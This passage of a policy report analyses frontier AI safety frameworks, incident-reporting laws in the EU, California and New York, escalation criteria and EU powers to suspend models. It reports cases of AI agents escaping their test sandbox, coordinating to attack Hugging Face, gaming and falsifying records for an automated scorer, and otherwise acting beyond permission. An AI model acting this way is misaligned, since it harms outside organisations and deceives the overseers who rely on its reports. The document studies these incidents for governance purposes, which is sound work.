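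The last condition stops two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose the invented Californian company blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival with an equally capable model blocks 60%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the Californian company could drop to 65%. The rival could not then go below 60%, even with the same clause, because it is already the less protective of the two. But if a third developer with no such clause released a model that blocked only 20%, both companies could lower their rates towards 20%. Each would only have to judge that the extra risk was small, which is easier when the third developer's model is already on sale.

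Anthropic's policy works the other way round, promising a delay only in certain competitive situations. It makes two promises about models that cross its research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make strong safety arguments and its own protections are worse. Neither promise applies if even one rival without strong safety arguments is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation in a tight race.

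Under the first promise, Anthropic can also end its delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress could end the delay without anyone making the model safer. But if the argument that other developers already create the risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves.

ConductAtlas found a milder statement in Google DeepMind's framework, where the company acknowledges that its security measures have their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. The company could come to use this as a reason to relax the measures, but the statement does not permit it to do so.

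### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with conditional promises. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred the more flexible system to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

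Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough.

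One of the policy's designers defended the revision in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal and that the designers hoped company practices would become a minimum standard for regulation. This explains why they could give up the promise to pause without feeling that the policy had failed. But the public could judge the policy only by its text, which committed the company to pause.

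Critics saw the change as a warning about the whole field. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, which quotes Painter, adds that the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to loosen its safeguards at the time, though the timing alone does not show that the pressure caused the change. A year earlier, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had cited a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who expected voluntary governance to work only until AI came close to human level, when competitive pressure would take over.

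Anthropic's argument is strong against a long pause by one company, but weaker as a reason to drop every unconditional promise, because a promise could have had a time limit. OpenAI's two-week stop in August suggests that a leading developer can withstand a short pause. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

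### What Anthropic held back in 2026

Anthropic went further than its revised policy required in the first half of 2026, when it withheld its most powerful model, Mythos, from the public. It later released the model, and the White House then shut it down, according to a timeline by The Next Web. Anthropic's staff already relied on Mythos in their work while the company withheld it from the public.

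Anthropic also paused some training and testing during the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after disclosing three incidents in July, the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that one of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1.

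On November 30 Anthropic added a pause on general release until its misuse filters improve, a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, and a 14-day wait before research use. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the release pause is meant to keep safety measures in step with development. The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could still supply selected customers.

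The delay to pretraining probably slows progress the least. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by three and a half to five months.

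Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's. They explain that the delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposed that AI might need only six more generations to reach the level he fears, in which case the waits would total only 84 days even if each one stopped all progress.

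Besides adding time, a delay can let a company move staff to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. If these staff make the weights harder to steal before January, the delay will have reduced risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Better security would be a more useful measure of the delay's success than the number of days lost.

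### Telling a binding rule from a revisable one

An outsider can first check whether a commitment appears in the company's policy. On December 2, two days after the November announcement, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current. That version contains neither the 14-day wait nor the pause on general release. Amodei described the measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, the company can drop them without the board approval required to change the policy.

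The next check is whether the company set the standard before it saw the result. OpenAI's Critical clause fails because the company worked out the necessary safeguards only as Astra approached the threshold. Its 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts passes if staff apply it to alerts raised after the rule was set.

A company can also revise its thresholds soon after it becomes harder to show that a model hasn't crossed them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the research threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of revisions that this was becoming difficult to rule out confidently, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy. It redefined the research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July definition, steady or slowing overall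 progress would not count, even if AI was making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

This sequence deserves suspicion, but it does not prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid it. The threshold is hard to define, and the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before its policy required one. A smaller case from 2024 is clearer, because Anthropic relaxed a deadline after missing it. The company completed a round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy extended the interval from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and argued that the old schedule led to rushed tests, which may well be true.

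Some revisions make a policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Outsiders have to compare the old and new wording to tell whether a revision makes a policy stricter, and Anthropic publishes marked-up versions that make this easier. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, by January 1, 2027. It reported in October 2026 that it had met the goal. Anthropic assessed its own success, but readers can check its claim against the original wording.

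Outside review would make such claims easier to trust, but Anthropic's current policy requires a full review of a Risk Report only if either the Trust asks for one or a model has crossed the research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

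Finally, an outsider should check which of a company's documents the law applies to. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also uses separate documents where its legal duties differ from its policy. A regulator may have no power to enforce a promise to halt that appears only in a voluntary document.

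## Deciding when an incident calls for escalation

Incidents, like test scores, can be evidence for suspending a model. An incident is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes harm, either while a customer is using it or during the developer's own tests. Before an incident can lead to a suspension, someone has to notice it, establish that an AI system helped cause it, and check whether it meets a legal definition. The developer then reports it, and an authority decides whether to act.

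The EU, Californian and New York rules require incidents to be reported to officials, but a report does not automatically suspend the model. Officials need a separate legal power to order a suspension.

### What the law counts as an incident

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
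- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. The AI Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, does. As published in July 2025, the Code allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

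California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
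- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last item does not apply during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

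New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same criteria but allows only 72 hours, or 24 in cases of imminent danger, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If the facts are unclear and a developer spends two weeks investigating, it might argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident under Californian law. In New York, the period would already have started if the early evidence was strong enough.

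### One incident on several clocks

Suppose the invented Californian company has signed the EU Code and also sells its model in New York. The model is working as an agent for the bank in Frankfurt. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company discovers that the agent has escaped its control, broken into a hospital's network and shut down equipment, seriously injuring a patient. The agent is still active in the network, so other patients are in danger.

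| Latest time to report | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | California and New York, 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Wednesday, March 3 | EU Code, 2 days | Only if the shutdown seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | New York, 72 hours | Loss of control that caused an injury |
| Saturday, March 6 | EU Code, 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach |
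| Thursday, March 11 | EU Code, 10 days | Only if the patient dies |
| Tuesday, March 16 | California, 15 days | Loss of control that caused an injury |
| Tuesday, March 16 | EU Code, 15 days | Serious harm to health |

New York's regulator could have a full report 12 days before California's, although the company is based in California. If the agent had broken into the hospital without harming or endangering anyone, the two American laws would probably have required no report, but the five-day European deadline would still have applied.

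### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules like these pick out the incidents that matter. They drew up their own criteria for passing a case to the international level, borrowing from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and then applied them to ten incidents. An assessor goes through the criteria in order:

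1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude this field, as it often does for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
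4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversible harm.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
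8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, and it follows from either criterion 3 alone or severe harm combined with spread across borders. "Alert" means they should share information or offer help, for example after a near miss. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

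| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without their consent | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
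| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have revealed the danger but did not cause it |
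| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network planted false stories for chatbots to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. Other cases depended more on judgment. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of the paper's severity scale. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine them. Gomez and colleagues escalated both anyway because they considered the accumulated harm severe. That seems sensible, but someone who applied the scale more strictly could have followed the same flowchart and decided not to escalate.

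The sample is also small, and the two Russian cases overlap. Gomez and colleagues both wrote and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They recommend exercises in which people from several institutions work through the same cases. The study shows that the criteria can be applied and where they are difficult to apply, but ten cases are too few to establish how often they would miss a real danger or raise a false alarm.

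### How reporting rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to missed incidents. The most serious is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone design a weapon, or find that a thief has copied the weights, but the resulting attack would happen elsewhere and perhaps months later. By the time anyone confirmed a death, it could be too late to contain the danger. Criterion 3 avoids this delay by copying the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox.

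Gomez and colleagues find that only one current trigger, SB 53's clause on deception, works without confirmed harm. The EU Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches arguably does too, since it covers stolen weights whether or not anyone has used them. SB 53's reporting duty covers stolen weights only if they lead to death or injury. The paper suggests a broader duty because it quotes the definition from the law's whistleblower section, under which property damage is enough.

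Rules that assess each incident separately also miss harm that accumulates across incidents. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 of the sexual images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the total harm was far greater. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining incidents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

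Some legal thresholds are too hard for most companies to apply in the days after an incident. To decide whether an incident infringed EU obligations on fundamental rights, a developer must identify the relevant obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data.

SB 53's catastrophic threshold is easier to test but extremely high. DORA instead uses several lower thresholds for a major incident:

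| | SB 53's catastrophic threshold | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients, affected |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage | More than €100,000 in financial impact |
| Duration | None | More than 24 hours |
| Geography | None | Two or more EU countries |

Suppose a faulty agent locks 10,000 of the Frankfurt bank's 60,000 customers (17%) out of their accounts for 30 hours. The customers live in Germany and Austria, and the failure costs the bank €2 million. The incident meets all four of DORA's tests. It falls far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold, because nobody has died and the loss is a tiny fraction of $1 billion. SB 53 sets lower thresholds for some events, such as a single injury if the developer lost control of the model, but it has no comparable threshold for a large, non-violent failure.

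DORA's loss threshold of €100,000 is a trivial sum for a large bank, and an AI regulator with similarly low thresholds would receive many reports that required no action. Low thresholds are therefore better for requiring reports than for suspending deployment automatically.

The remaining pattern is harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that alone were a trigger, it would fire every week and people would soon ignore it, but without any trigger, regulators would never hear about the harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest following banks, which track fraud losses and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. An AI rule might require a report if the share of users at risk rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, roughly 200,000 more people, and stayed there for four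 weeks.

Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures what it calls "disempowerment potential", so their figures can't be added together. Until companies share definitions and collect data continuously, each will in effect decide for itself what level is normal.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack began in an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could really do. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use with safeguards. The other was a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

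Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

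Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed they recognised it as out of bounds and unethical. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

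The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in their report. They did not examine the earlier warnings, so the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report. The right-hand column shows how the criteria and the laws apply to those events.

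| Date | What happened | What could have applied |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission; an internal team noticed this around the same time | Criterion 3, if this counts as losing control; otherwise criterion 8 |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to the message board; they advised that the test need not stop | Criterion 4 as well, because the episodes shared a cause |
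| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service, and took it offline | Criterion 3 on almost any reading; possibly SB 53's deception clause |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed | No new finding |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Criterion 5, but OpenAI did not yet know of the harm |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face | The EU Code's five-day deadline, if the Code covered these models |

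The incident easily meets criterion 1 because agents carried out the attack. Criterion 2 is less certain because Gomez and colleagues defer to the exclusions in existing law and propose none themselves. If an assessor adopted the EU's limit to models already on the market, the main model would be excluded, and its part in the attack might never be assessed under criterion 3.

Otherwise, criterion 3 would have led to escalation by July 5, six days before the break-in, and perhaps as early as May 26. The later criteria would have been weaker grounds. The known damage probably falls short of level 4, and two companies contained the attack without obvious help from governments. Copying private code is hard to reverse, but there is no clear sign that it caused lasting damage in another country. Without criterion 3, the incident would probably have led to a near-miss alert in early July. The case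 for escalation therefore depends almost entirely on what "loss of control" means, which the phrase leaves open.

### The attack under the law

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute leaves more room for doubt. Its deception clause requires no injury, and its exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception, while OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym, measured hacking.

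Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. In these cases, the deception was aimed at the automated scorer, not human staff. A regulator could argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, but it would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and that the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The clause might have applied, but the company's lawyers would have had good grounds to dispute that.

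If the clause had applied from July 5, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the attack was over. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. A quick report could have given officials time to ask why the tests had resumed.

The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting duty begins when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and one of its agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI could reply that the tested version lacked the commercial version's safeguards. If the duty applied, the Code's five-day reporting period would have run from July 20 to July 25. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on July 21, so it was quick enough once it understood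 what had happened.

The longest delay came before that, while OpenAI failed to recognise the problem. Reporting deadlines do little to shorten such a delay because they start only when a company discovers a problem. A rule on how staff must respond to alarms would have helped more. On June 27, staff could let the test continue because nothing required them to stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts, adopted in August, would have made pausing the default.

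California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. The state still has to prove these allegations. The caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. A state can therefore act on an incident that its AI law may not cover, although California sued four months after this one.

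### Why developers have little reason to report

Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". For most types of AI incident, nearly all the early evidence is in the developer's systems, and the developer has the least institutional incentive to report it. Reporting it may lead to an investigation, a delay or a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to potential victims and to competitors, who learn about a weakness without having to find it themselves.

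The legal penalties do little to change this. A large developer that fails to report faces at most $1 million per violation in California, and at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. Suppose a report carries a 10% chance of an unnecessary suspension costing $50 million, the figure used in the earlier example. Reporting then costs the company $5 million on average, five times California's maximum penalty. Not reporting would cost less even if the state were certain to find out, unless lawsuits or lost customers added to the cost.

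Companies sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that disclosure became easier after OpenAI had disclosed first. A lack of reports from other developers is therefore poor evidence that they have had no incidents.

The victim may see the harm before the developer does. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had the evidence about the agents but did not yet know about the harm. The connection became clear only when the two companies compared stolen credentials on July 20. An authority receiving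 reports from both companies might have found the connection sooner, if OpenAI had reported its earlier warnings.

Some influence campaigns leave no trace in any developer's systems. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists had to uncover certain state-run influence operations. Requiring developers to report incidents would not have revealed those operations, so an incident authority also needs other sources.

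California's SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, and it protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they disclose a serious danger. New York's act has no such protection. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. This gives companies less reason to avoid reporting, but the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

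None of this creates a duty to report near misses, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that does. International aviation rules, by contrast, require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle. A reporting duty would cover events like the warnings of May and June. But OpenAI published those warnings voluntarily in August, and California's complaint now accuses it of having ignored or missed such signs. Other developers may conclude that disclosing warnings is risky. A near-miss law could reduce that fear by barring the use of a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving the company liable for the conduct described.

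## Powers to order a suspension that are already law

The European Union has detailed legal powers to stop a frontier model, and it has been able to use them since August 2, 2026. Most other governments would have to rely on laws on other subjects, such as data protection or online content.

### How the EU can stop a general-purpose model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Officials need different evidence to act under each of four articles of the AI Act. Article 90 covers alerts from a panel of scientists, Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations of a model, and Article 93 covers measures against it, up to a recall.

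| Step | What officials need | Known use by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | None |
| Request for information | A need for the information to assess compliance | Yes, from August 24 |
| Evaluation | Too little information to assess compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Order to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | None |
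| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A judgment that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Urgent interim order | An urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | None |
| Fine | A breach, whether intentional or negligent | None |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and at least 31 must agree to issue an alert, because the rule in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information, which needs the approval of only a third of the members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one.

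*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, lets the Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and any other access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. This makes it harder for the company to train the model to pass the official tests. But neither the Act nor the regulation specifies what test result should lead to a suspension.

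The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting information, access to a model or a measure. If, during a dialogue about a measure, the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case without ordering a suspension.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall doesn't mention an evaluation. Read literally, the article lets the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it needs to order a risk reduction such as a better filter. A company would argue that a harsher measure cannot need less evidence, and the EU's courts might well agree, because they require measures to be proportionate. The Commission would therefore be wise to evaluate a model before restricting, withdrawing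 or recalling it.

This process could be slow. Suppose the AI Office gives the invented Californian company two weeks to supply documents and then tests its model for four weeks. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond to a proposed measure, so a withdrawal would come after about eight weeks. The bank in Frankfurt could keep using the model during that time. The Act sets no deadline for the documents or the tests, so a real case might take much longer.

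An interim order would be faster, because since August 10 the procedural regulation has allowed the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must show urgency and a *prima facie* breach, meaning one that appears likely on first examination. Because it must show a breach, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead if the company had followed every rule and its model still broke into four networks.

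The interim power may also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation itself, under articles of the Act that authorise rules on evaluations and fines. A company could argue that only the Act can create a power to keep a product off the market. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses, even though Article 93 uses the word "request". The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, far more than the $50 million that a suspension cost in the earlier example. Unlike the Californian penalty, this fine could make obeying cheaper than refusing. It would come late, because the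 company first gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

All these measures apply only to the EU market. The Commission could cut off access for the bank in Frankfurt but not for the shipbuilder in Busan, and the company could probably keep using the model internally in California.

### What the Commission has done so far

In guidance on the August start date, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which are informal, "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues fall short.

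On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question is whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission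 was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated on November 5, mentions the meeting but no alert.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers Constantin cites think this excludes the tests. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally describes a planned trial, and OpenAI never planned for its agents to reach Hugging Face. The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. Companies must notify it of the most advanced models while still developing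 them, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before launch. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could withdraw a model from the market but could not stop the tests that caused the damage.

Staffing is another limit. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A few dozen people can send questions to every large developer but would struggle to evaluate several models at once.

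### The Code of Practice and unacceptable risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves the first decision about whether to stop to the company that signs it. The company must define levels of risk in measurable terms, explain which it considers acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

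If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and reassess the risks before it proceeds. This requirement goes further than an ordinary product rule because it also covers development and use inside the company. Its weakness is that the company chooses the level of risk it will accept, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024.

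But signatories must send their safety frameworks to the AI Office, so the Commission can compare a company's decision with the company's own standard. The Code can therefore supply the precise threshold that Article 93 lacks. Suppose the invented company's framework says that breaking into three networks is unacceptable, and the company sells a model that broke into four. It would not automatically have broken the Act, because signing the Code is voluntary. But it would have lost its easiest way of proving compliance, and the Commission would have written evidence to support an interim order.

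The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it manages its risks adequately.

### How one country's ban spreads through the EU

The AI Act regulates AI models separately from the systems companies build on them, such as chatbots or programs that screen job applicants. National authorities supervise many of these systems, and the Act has a procedure for extending one country's ban to the rest of the EU. This is the most developed cross-border suspension procedure in AI law, because it sets deadlines, lets other countries object and requires them all to follow the result.

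Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company must correct every copy it has supplied anywhere in the EU. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

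The other national authorities then have three months to object. If none does, the Act treats the measure as justified, and every national authority must restrict the system without undue delay. If one objects, or if the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, *Article 81* gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified. If it is, all member states must restrict the system. Otherwise, the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it.

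Suppose a firm in Munich builds a program for screening job applicants on the Californian company's model and sells it to employers across the EU. On Monday, March 6, 2028, the German authority finds that the program breaks the rules, and the firm does nothing about it.

| Latest date | If nobody objects | If Austria objects |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | The firm's time to correct the program runs out | The same |
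| March 28 | Germany bans the program and notifies the others | The same |
| June 28 | The ban counts as justified, and other countries must follow | The Commission is still reviewing the ban |
| September 28 | No further decision | The Commission decides for the whole EU |

So Austrian employers could legally use the program for up to six months after Germany banned it. For practices the Act prohibits outright, the periods shorten to 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision. Since December 2, 2026, these practices have included selling a system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

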